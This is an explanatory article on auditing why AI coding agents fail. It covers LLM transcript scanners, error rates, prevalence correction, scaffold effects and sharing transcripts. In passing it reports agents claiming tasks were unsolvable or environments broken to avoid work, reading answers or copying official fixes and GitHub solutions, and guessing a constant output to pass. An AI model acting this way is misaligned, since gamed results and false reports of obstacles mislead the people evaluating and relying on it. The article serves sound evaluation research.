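| No refusal | The agent earnestly tries to solve the task |
| Partial refusal | The agent shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

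The scanner reads the whole transcript, which takes more compute than stopping at the first refusal but avoids mislabeling agents that refuse at first and then comply.

A trial on ten transcripts, and then ten more, showed that the language model sometimes continued the hacking puzzle instead of grading the transcript. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise telling the model that its job is to grade, and marking where the transcript begins and ends. Models used to scan transcripts also sometimes report events that never happened. To reduce these errors, the researchers recommend asking the model to explain its reasoning before it gives a label and requiring it to cite the relevant messages, which a person can look up.

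The next step was to compare the scanner with human labels on 400 transcripts. One researcher did the labeling, because refusals are fairly objective. The scanner chose the right category 99.0% of the time. (The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model but credits the result to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved it.)

While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable or the container was broken. They added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and checked the revised scanner against their validation set again. A fair test of the new definition would need fresh labels, because the researchers had revised it after seeing those transcripts. In coding audits, containers do sometimes break, and a scanner using this definition could count a correct report of a fault as a refusal.

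Text search works better for standard error messages. In the invented audit, searching the tool results for "command not found" would catch the run with the broken editing tool. But it would miss the Terminal-Bench run described earlier, where the message was "sudo: not found", and it would flag every agent that hit the error but worked around it. A rubric could require the scanner to determine whether a needed program was missing and whether the agent found another way to do the work, and to cite the error and the agent's last attempt to get past it.

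Researchers do much of the practical work with two tools, Inspect Scout and Docent. Inspect Scout is an open-source program that the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs. It can run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel and includes ready-made ones for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model has detected it is being tested. Users of Docent, which Transluce makes, describe a behavior in ordinary language, and a language model searches the transcripts for it. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

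### Misses, false alarms and rare flaws

Four measures describe how well a scanner's flags match human labels.

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of transcripts with the flaw that the scanner flags.
- Specificity is the share of transcripts without the flaw that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.
- F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1:

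F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The refusal scanner's F1 was 0.998 when its only task was to detect whether the agent had refused. Few scanners score nearly as high, and F1 can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are fairly high. Suppose a scanner has a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.89, and reads 1,000 transcripts.

| | Flaw in 3% of transcripts | Flaw in 50% of transcripts |
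|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with the flaw | 30 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 22 | 370 |
| Missed cases | 8 | 130 |
| False alarms | 107 | 55 |
| Precision | 17% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The scanner is equally good at telling flawed transcripts from sound ones in both columns, but when the flaw is rare, most of its flags are false alarms because it has so many sound transcripts to misjudge. An F1 score from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how the scanner will do on another where the flaw is more or less common.

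### Testing scanners on four benchmark flaws

Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four flaws that can make a benchmark result misleading. Ground truth access means the agent could see the answer. A tool failure is a fault in the software or services the agent depends on. Answer format ambiguity means the instructions leave out a requirement that the grader enforces. Guessing vulnerability means an agent could pass by guessing.

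Both the scanners and the human graders scored each transcript from 0 (no evidence of the flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether runs pass), and a score of 2 or more counted as a flag. The researchers refined the prompts on one set of transcripts, in which they planted extra flaws because natural ones were scarce. They then froze the prompts and tested them on other transcripts without planted flaws. They gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identical instructions.

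| Flaw | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing vulnerability | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Ground truth access | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Answer format ambiguity | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
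| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Unstated requirements and broken tools, the two flaws with the lowest scores, matter most to someone auditing failures because they cause sound work to fail. The F1 for tool failures is low partly because they are rare. GPT-5.4's precision of 0.16 implies that only about 3% of the transcripts had one.

The two models often disagreed about tool failures. Their agreement was 0.18 on a version of Cohen's kappa that gives more weight to larger disagreements. Many of the disagreements were on CORE-Bench, where setting up the software is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often labeled missing packages a tool failure, while Sonnet correctly treated them as intentional. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 gave one conversation the highest score for a leaked answer, although the service agent had only told the customer which order contained a tablet.

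These mistakes come from missing information about how the benchmark is supposed to work, so a scanner needs the task's design as well as the transcript. Answering some questions also requires running the code, which OpenAI's investigator agents could do in the audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

Mohl and colleagues also tried combining the two models. Counting a flag from either one raised sensitivity for ground truth access to 0.75 but lowered specificity to 0.80. A stricter rule that relied on agreement lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. They report that combinations often did better than either model alone, but by F1 this held for only one of the four flaws, answer format ambiguity.

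Even so, the scanners found real problems. One CORE-Bench task tells the agent to run three scripts and report the labels in the resulting plot, but the agent read the labels from the plotting script without running anything. In a SWE-bench Verified run, Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's version history, found the official fix and copied it, including the comments.

Mohl and colleagues say that a random manual check would probably have missed some of the problems. The correct output for one Terminal-Bench task is a single digit, so a guess has a 10% chance of being right. One agent tried to pass by writing a program that always returned the same digit. The attempt failed, but both scanners flagged it. Someone who read ten of the study's 85 Terminal-Bench transcripts at random would have had a 12% chance of picking that agent's transcript.

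The accuracy figures are uncertain. The human graders could see the scanners' output on the test transcripts, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often. The graders also reasonably disagreed with one another about what counted as a flaw. The sample contained only ten confirmed tool failures, so GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 0.74 has a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

### From a flag rate to a prevalence

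Suppose the auditor runs a tool-failure scanner on all 240 failures in the invented audit and it flags 48 of them, or 20%. That share includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If p is the true prevalence, the expected flag rate is

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for p:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

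With GPT-5.4's sensitivity of 0.74 and specificity of 0.89, p = (0.20 + 0.89 − 1)/(0.74 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.09/0.63, or about 14%, which would be about 34 of the 240 failures. The scanner would have caught about 25 of them, missed 9 and raised 23 false alarms. The correction gives only the total, so someone still has to read the 48 flagged transcripts to find out which flags are right.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978, and recommends it for results that depend on a model's judgments.

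The corrected figure is only as accurate as the measured error rates. If the scanner's sensitivity were 0.42, the lower end of its interval, the same flag rate would imply a prevalence of 29%, compared with 10% at a sensitivity of 1. A scanner with a specificity of 0.89 flags about 11% of transcripts even when none has the flaw. If it flagged only 8%, the formula would give a negative prevalence, and all the flags could be false alarms.

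The method becomes unreliable when a scanner barely distinguishes flawed transcripts from sound ones. Sonnet's tool-failure scanner flagged 17% of the flawed transcripts (a sensitivity of 0.17) and 8% of the sound ones (a specificity of 0.92). The denominator in the correction is the difference between these two rates, which is only 0.09. A flag rate of 20% would then give an impossible prevalence of 133%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small.

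That paper also says that evaluators can apply a scanner's error rates measured on one agent to another only if the scanner errs at the same rate on both. This is a strong assumption, given how badly GPT-5.4 misread conversations with simulated customers. The auditor in the invented audit should measure the scanner's errors on that audit's own failures. Dubois and colleagues advise retesting the scanner whenever its underlying model changes.

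### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by Princeton researchers, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. The team used Docent, with GPT-5 as the reader, to scan only 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks. The analysis of failures covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks.

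The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged three problems on the two benchmarks that involve programming. In SciCode, agents implement scientific algorithms. Its full tasks are so hard that a run counted as a success here if it passed any subtask.

| Problem | SciCode failures | SciCode successes | CORE-Bench failures | CORE-Bench successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | 11% | 0% | 63% | 28% |
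| Tool-use failure | 98% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| Environmental barrier | 44% | 28% | 40% | 11% |

Tool-use failures appeared in nearly every failed run, but they were just as common in successful ones, so they explain almost nothing about why a run failed. The instruction category is hard to compare across benchmarks because each had a different rubric. On SciCode the scanner checked for anything other than valid Python in the final answer, and on CORE-Bench for wrong field names or data types in a report.

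The rubric for environmental barriers covered only problems that the agent could not get past, yet GPT-5 flagged such a barrier in 11% of successful CORE-Bench runs. Some of these agents may have avoided the barrier by taking a shortcut, and some of the flags may be wrong.

The researchers checked some of the flags by hand and published results for three rubrics.

| Benchmark and rubric | Flags checked | Flags that were correct |
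|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research), instruction following | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench, checking results | 31 | 100% |
| TAU-bench (airline customer service), instruction following | 36 | 94% |

These are good results, but they measure only precision. Kapoor and colleagues explain that misses are much harder to check in long, complex transcripts. They also mention checking one SciCode rubric but don't give the result, and they publish no precision figure for environmental barriers. The true share of failures that involved a barrier could be well above 40% if the scanner missed many barriers, or well below 40% if it raised many false alarms.

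The analysis's most valuable discovery was that a scaffold from TAU-bench's official code gave agents worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. The team found this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and then threw out the results. Scores alone would probably not have revealed the leak. The finding didn't depend on a percentage, and once the scanner had flagged the leak, a person could confirm it by comparing two files.

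### When the same model grades twice

Dan Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* (2026) tests how consistent a model's judgments are. Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, labels some solutions "tasteful", based partly on grades from a language model. Luu had a coding agent rerun the grading ten times on the same solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, using Sonnet 4.6, which appeared to be the benchmark's original grader. The new verdict differed from the published one 23% of the time.

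Most of the instability came from the question about relative taste, where judgments flipped in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for whether the code followed the project's practices and 3% for the task's own rubric. The test used finished code rather than transcripts, but it suggests that an auditor should avoid broad questions such as "Did the agent work carefully?" and should probably ask specific ones, such as "Did the agent run a test after its last edit?"

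Repeating the judgment and taking the most common answer removes some of the randomness, and would have changed about 21% of the published verdicts. But repetition doesn't fix a mistake the model makes every time. When Luu switched the grader to GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half for both models, and the test doesn't show which grader was right.

Mohl and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the GPT-5.4 scanner for ground truth access had an agreement of 0.74, far higher than the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet on tool failures. A scanner can therefore be fairly consistent while another model reads the same transcripts quite differently. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of models that check transaction agents, cites earlier work by Kamoi and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude found far fewer real errors in model answers than people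 did. Checking the models' answers for consistency did not help.

### Do scanners just move the problem?

Auditors read transcripts because an automatic grade can mislead. A critic can object that a scanner is also an automatic grader, with its own vague instructions, missing context and random errors. Someone then has to evaluate the scanner, and that evaluation may need checking too.

Agreement between models doesn't answer this objection, because models can share mistakes. In a test by Kirgis and colleagues, people and language models judged whether each of 50 customer-service tasks had a flawed specification. The people found 25 flawed tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29, including at least six that the people considered sound. Dubois and colleagues also warn that models sometimes favor their own output or that of similar models, which is a reason not to rely on Claude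 alone to audit Claude.

But a scanner can be useful even if it is less reliable than a grader, because a person can check the messages it flags, as with the leak in TAU-bench. Rejecting a false alarm takes only the person's time. The scanner's question can also be much easier than the agent's task. A model that could not repair the time-zone bug in the invoice program may still detect that the agent never opened the file with the conversion. People can end the chain of evaluations by reading a sample of the same transcripts and counting the scanner's mistakes.

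The case for using language models to read transcripts is strongest for visible events, such as a refusal or a missing program. It is weaker for questions about why a fix was wrong, which may require as much understanding of the code as writing a correct fix. In AgentRx, for example, the language-model reader often disagreed with the human annotators about the cause of a failure. For such questions, a scanner's unchecked percentages are not a substitute for human reading.

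### Reading what the scanner did not flag

If people check only the flagged transcripts, they can measure the scanner's precision but not how many cases it missed.

In Mohl and colleagues' sample for answer format ambiguity, people confirmed 20 cases, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of them, an unweighted sensitivity of 70%. But people had read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones. Weighting to correct for this lowered the estimated sensitivity to 25%.

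In the invented audit, the auditor could read all 48 transcripts that the tool-failure scanner flagged and a random 40 of the 192 that it did not. Suppose 25 of the flags are correct and two of the 40 unflagged transcripts also contain a tool failure. Scaling up to all 192 gives about 2 × 192/40 ≈ 10 missed cases, so the estimated total is 35 tool-failure cases and the scanner's sensitivity is about 25/35, or 71%. Because the sample contains only two missed cases, the true number of missed cases could be anywhere from about 3 to 32, and the sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 44% to 90%. The auditor could narrow this range by reading more unflagged transcripts, but not by running the scanner again.

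Labelers should see these transcripts in mixed order, without knowing which ones the scanner flagged. The 40 randomly sampled failures that the auditor read at the start include unflagged transcripts, but they make a poor test if they were used to develop the rubric. Also, only four of them are runs with missing programs, which is too few to measure sensitivity.

*Catching One in Five* argues that evaluators should correct the reported result for the scanner's measured miss rate, not just list the miss rate beside it. For example, if a scanner catches one case in five, raises no false alarms, and flags 2% of transcripts, the true prevalence is 10%.

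A scanner also finds only what its rubric describes. A scanner asked to look for missing programs can read all 240 failures without reporting that in 12 of the first 40, the agent stopped searching before it found the bug.

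## How far the findings carry to other models, tasks and dates

Random sampling lets an auditor generalize from the transcripts people read to all the runs on the list. In the invented audit, wrong diagnosis caused 12 of the 40 failures, so it probably caused between 18% and 45% of all 240. That interval doesn't cover how the agent will fail on other coding work, because the benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of the coding work people do. Reading all 240 failures would remove the sampling uncertainty, but predictions about other coding work would remain just as uncertain.

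For the second step, the auditor needs evidence about what happens to failures when the scaffold, the tasks, the model or the date changes.

### Another scaffold

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench that range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. The failure rates are therefore 42% and 20%, so at least half of the model's failures in Claude Code would not have occurred in ForgeCode. These are leaderboard entries from different teams, and some may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark.

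A controlled comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller differences in the pass rate. It tested three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The pass rates of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 stayed within two percentage points across scaffolds, while that of Inkling, a weaker model, varied by 7.5 points.

GLM-5.3 had nearly equal pass rates in two scaffolds, mini-swe-agent and Pi, but failed mostly different tasks. By the paper's paired counts, it failed 28 tasks in mini-swe-agent and 22 in Pi, with only seven in common. The scaffold doesn't explain all of the difference, since the same agent often gets a different result when it repeats a task. Still, if one auditor read the mini-swe-agent failures and another read the Pi failures, they would be reading about largely different bugs.

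The scaffold causes some failures. Pi and a third scaffold, OpenCode, gave the agent one copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt part of the project with its own copy and the grader crashed. Five of these runs are among Kimi K3's 26 failures in Pi, and an audit of the same model in mini-swe-agent would find no failures of this kind.

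How a run ends can also depend more on the scaffold than on the model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and sorted the failures with a fixed rule.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: failures labeled "reasoning" | MiniMax M2.5: failures labeled "reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 20 of 27 | 15 of 33 |
| OpenCode | 15 of 25 | 16 of 28 |
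| OpenHands | 3 of 25 | 1 of 29 |

Both models accepted a wrong solution or reached the turn limit more often in OpenHands than in OpenCode. Part of this difference comes from the stopping rules, because OpenHands stopped runs at 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit and let them continue until time ran out.

Where an agent first fails seems to carry over somewhat better. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares four models in mini-swe-agent with the same models in three other scaffolds, on 58 chains of coding requests. When a model failed a chain in both scaffolds, its first failure was at the same request in 139 of 264 cases (53%).

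A scaffold can also create a failure mode that looks like a weakness of the model. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested two versions of a scaffold on a model with a context window of only about 20,000 tokens. The first supplied the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Someone reading failures from the first version might conclude that the model forgets what it has read, although changing the scaffold prevented many of them. The second version made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped. Most agents also now work with far larger windows.

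### Other tasks

Causes of failure can depend heavily on the tasks. An auditor who had read only the GPT-5 failures on SWE-bench Verified from Kim and colleagues' study would have advised the developer to work on how the agent writes fixes. On PolyBench Verified, however, the same agent mostly needed help finding the relevant code.

A single sentence in the instructions can change how an agent works. SWE-Bench Pro's template tells agents that the tests are taken care of and that they don't need to write any. According to *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk about a rival benchmark from the data company Datacurve, this discouraged even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 from checking their own work. If a study finds that an agent rarely writes tests, the template may be the cause, and the finding may not hold under other instructions.

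DeepSWE includes nothing about writing tests, and its prompts are about half as long. Shi reports that Claude models left out part of a multi-part request in about two-thirds of the runs the team examined, for example by supporting only one of two required ways to call a function. Shi gives no exact counts in the talk.

Dan Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* argues that DeepSWE's results don't help Luu choose an agent for Luu's own work. The benchmark has 113 tasks, and each model attempts each task four times. GPT-5.5 scores 67% and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 54%. The two tie on 34 tasks, GPT-5.5 does better on 57 and Opus does better on 22. Only four of the 79 tasks where they differ are in Rust, which Luu often uses coding agents for. In the other languages, Luu uses agents for trivial problems or not at all. The four Rust tasks involve a JavaScript engine, a file-search tool,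 a program for processing SVG images and a WebAssembly interpreter, and only one vaguely resembles anything Luu did in the past year.

Luu's argument about scores applies equally to causes of failure. If one task in 113 is like a programmer's own work, that programmer could read every failed run on the benchmark and find at most four relevant transcripts per model.

DeepSWE still has strengths. Its tasks come from 91 active projects, so no single codebase dominates, and many of the people who wrote them maintain those projects. Datacurve commissioned the tasks instead of taking them from past code changes, so models are less likely to have memorized the answers. A split of 57 to 22 is far too uneven to be chance, so GPT-5.5 is better at tasks of this kind. And no benchmark of this size could match the work of every programmer. Its results are useful to Luu if the skills it tests, such as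 finding the relevant code and meeting every part of a request, carry over to other projects. That is plausible, but the benchmark alone can't show it. Luu found that even a benchmark that resembles a task can rank models in the opposite order from the task itself.

An auditor can sometimes adjust for a difference in tasks. Suppose that 160 of the invented agent's 240 failures are in small projects and 80 are in large ones, and that wrong diagnosis causes 20% of the failures in small projects and 50% of those in large projects. Wrong diagnosis then causes (0.2 × 160 + 0.5 × 80)/240 = 30% of all failures. A company that expects 90% of its failures to be in large projects should expect wrong diagnosis to cause 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 50% = 47% of them. This works only if the company's large projects are like the benchmark's. The estimate would also be rough, because a random sample of 40 transcripts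 would include only about 13 from large projects, and a rate of 50% estimated from 13 transcripts has a confidence interval of about 26% to 74%.

Weighting cannot correct for work that a benchmark leaves out. Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too little refactoring and too few tasks where the difficulty is finding a bug. Brand and Denain describe SWE-bench Verified as limited to simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects.

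A METR researcher who studies how long a task AI can complete describes two more sources of bias. Benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years, which leaves out both routine work and work that is far out of reach. Tasks that a program can grade can also be used to train models, so agents have probably practiced more on these tasks than on others. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. An audit of runs on METR's tasks will therefore find few failures caused by misunderstandings with colleagues, even if such failures are common in offices.

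Results from real projects suggest that the gap between benchmarks and real work matters. Gorinova and colleagues cite a collection of 456,000 pull requests that agents wrote in 61,000 repositories. Projects accepted 35% to 64% of them, depending on the agent, while the best scores on SWE-bench Verified at the time were above 70%. The pull requests and the benchmark tasks were different work judged by different standards, so the difference between these percentages doesn't measure how much the benchmark overstates ability.

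### Newer models and repaired benchmarks

A new model can make an old list of failures obsolete, as the apparent decline in edit loops since 2024 suggests. It can also leave very few failures to read. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the tasks and fails four, which is too few to estimate how common any cause is. Dan and colleagues also offer a set of 51 hard tasks, on which the systems they tested score from 52.9% to 98.0%. This set gives auditors of weaker models more failures to read, but the researchers selected its tasks because models had failed them, so the causes found there don't represent the whole benchmark.

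The benchmark can change even if the model doesn't. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks. They fixed a fault in the old grader that had failed a combined 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also changed. An audit of the old runs would have counted these as failures, but they no longer occur on the repaired version.

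Changes to internet access can have the opposite effect. With the network open, one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of these. An auditor who sampled failures from the open-network run would have missed the other 114 tasks, which may well have been among the hardest for the model.

Some patterns appear across several systems. In all three models that Dan and colleagues tested, running a test after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success, after adjusting for scaffold, programming language and run length. They don't report adjusting for task difficulty, which may explain part of the link. How agents spent their time seemed to depend mainly on the model. In every scaffold, Inkling spent 42% to 51% of its time reading and searching. A habit that persists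 across scaffolds is more likely to appear in another scaffold, but it may not appear in a new version of the model.

### Searching for a general explanation

An auditor who knew why agents fail could predict failures on tasks that nobody has tried. Agents are much better at some tasks than at others that take people equally long. One researcher looked for simple properties that explain this in two of METR's task collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. The main hypotheses were that agents do best when they can check their progress easily, when they can improve a solution in small steps, when known methods are enough, and when the task resembles their training.

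The researcher placed GPT-5.4 in each task's environment and had it answer about 25 mostly yes-or-no questions about the task, such as whether the agent could check its exact score any number of times. For each task, the researcher then took two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2, and compared their success rates with the rates expected from the time a human expert needs. A task was unusually hard for AI if the models did worse than expected.

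None of the properties explained much. The three that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one of those effects was the opposite of what was expected. Among the other properties, only whether known methods were sufficient had a statistically significant effect, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures.

The researcher still thinks that the unevenness is real, and gives several possible reasons for the null result:

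- All the tasks are software tasks that a program can grade, so they may be too similar to show the pattern.
- GPT-5.4's answers may be unreliable, since the researcher spot-checked only some of them.
- A yes-or-no answer can be too crude for a property such as novelty.
- The estimates of human time are imprecise, and an agent that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have solved honestly.
- Several causes may act together and be hard to separate.

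The analysis used run results and task ratings but did not examine where each run went wrong, so reading transcripts could find causes it missed. But an auditor who reads 40 failures and concludes that the agent lacks new ideas should be cautious, because a much larger comparison found no clear sign that needing new ideas makes a task harder for agents than for people.

### Why long tasks are harder

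Agents also fail more often on tasks that take people longer. There are at least five competing explanations, and they predict different things in transcripts.

| Explanation | What failed runs should show | An experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks leave more to judgment | Bad choices where the instruction is open | State the right choice in the instruction |
| Long tasks need specialist knowledge | A wrong technical fact behind the decisive error | Supply the fact |
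| More steps mean more chances to slip | Unrelated slips that differ between attempts | Restart many times from just before the slip |
| A long record, or one with mistakes in it, leads to more mistakes | More errors after the first one | Remove the mistake from the record and keep the files as they are |
| Agents manage time and effort badly | A budget spent on one failing approach | Show the agent its remaining budget |

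The simplest version of the third explanation assumes that every step has the same risk h of a fatal error. The probability that the agent gets through n steps without one is then (1 − h)^n. With a risk of 1% per step, it would complete 37% of 100-step tasks and 13% of 200-step tasks. In measurements of real agents, however, the risk of failure falls as a run goes on, which contradicts this version.

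Early decisive errors are weaker evidence than they seem against the assumption that the risk of such an error is the same at every step. Two thirds of the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues studied failed. Among the failed runs, the median length was 27 steps and the median decisive error came at step 7. If all runs lasted 27 steps and the risk were constant, the median error would come at about step 10, because each run has at most one decisive error and so fewer runs are still at risk at later steps. The observed median is only slightly earlier, and variation in run length could account for the difference.

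Experimental evidence supports the fourth explanation. On long sequences of simple steps, models make more mistakes when their context already contains mistakes, though the effect is smaller when they reason before answering. In a coding transcript, however, errors may also cluster because one part of the task is hard. The experiment in the table avoids this problem because both versions of the run continue with the same task and files.

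Failed runs in Dan and colleagues' study produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as successful ones by the same model in the same scaffold. The agents may have persisted too long with a bad approach, but harder tasks would also produce longer runs. To distinguish the two explanations, someone reading the transcripts could find the step where the agent had good evidence that its approach was failing and check what it did next.

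### Who can repeat an audit

A second team can check an audit's labels only if it can read the same transcripts. SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish their transcripts. Dan and colleagues released all 5,778 transcripts from their comparison of scaffolds, and Vats and Golev released the raw logs of their 300 runs.

Other releases allow a partial audit. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page offers 36,289 individual results from 68 systems, which show which tasks each system failed but not why. Anyone can also run the tasks again. The benchmark platform Harbor provides a command that picks ten of the 113 tasks at random using a fixed seed, so two teams can get the same ten. However, these will be new runs, and the agent may fail differently. The teams should also apply the leaderboard's rules on failures. Epoch AI notes that timeouts and overfilled context windows count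 as failures, while faults at the model's provider don't count at all.

Model developers usually publish scores from their own tests without the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues write that the public must then trust the results without evidence, and they want transcripts to be released by default. They expect resistance on three grounds. Published transcripts can contaminate a benchmark, because they contain the tasks and often the solutions, which later models may learn in training. They can also expose trade secrets, such as a company's prompts and its model's reasoning, and can violate privacy if they include real users' code or messages.

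Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details from transcripts and letting approved independent evaluators read them under agreed conditions. An evaluator could then label a random sample of a company's failed runs using the company's definitions, and publish the counts and how often the labels agreed, but not the code. The evaluator would have to draw the sample from the full list of failed runs, since a company that chose the transcripts could leave out embarrassing ones. Everyone else would still have to trust the evaluator, but they would not have to rely on the company alone.

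### What an audit should report

The invented audit shows what others would need in order to judge how far its findings carry.

| Item | What to report | In the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Model version and effort setting, scaffold version, benchmark version, limits, network access, dates of the runs, and treatment of aborted runs | 240 failures from 800 runs, four on each of 200 bug-fixing tasks |
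| Draw | The method, the random seed and any weights | 40 failures, each with the same chance of selection |
| Readers | How many there were, how well they knew the code, what they saw first, and any help from a language model | Two people, who read the instruction before the tests |
| Definitions | The final wording, examples, and the rule for choosing one cause per run | "Wrong diagnosis" only if the agent saw the faulty code |
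| Agreement | Kappa before discussion, and again on new transcripts | 0.60 with the first definition, and not yet measured on new transcripts |
| Counts | Every category, including unclear runs and task defects, with intervals | 12 wrong diagnoses, 12 searches that stopped too soon, 6 missed requirements, 4 missing programs and 6 unclear; 8 of the 40 trace to defects |
| Transcripts | The files, with each label and the step it refers to, or the conditions for access | All 40, plus the list of 240 from which they came |

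Another team can use the full list of 240 to draw a new sample, and can use the step numbers to dispute a label without rereading the whole run. If the auditor can't publish the transcripts because of privacy or contamination, they can still publish everything else in the table.
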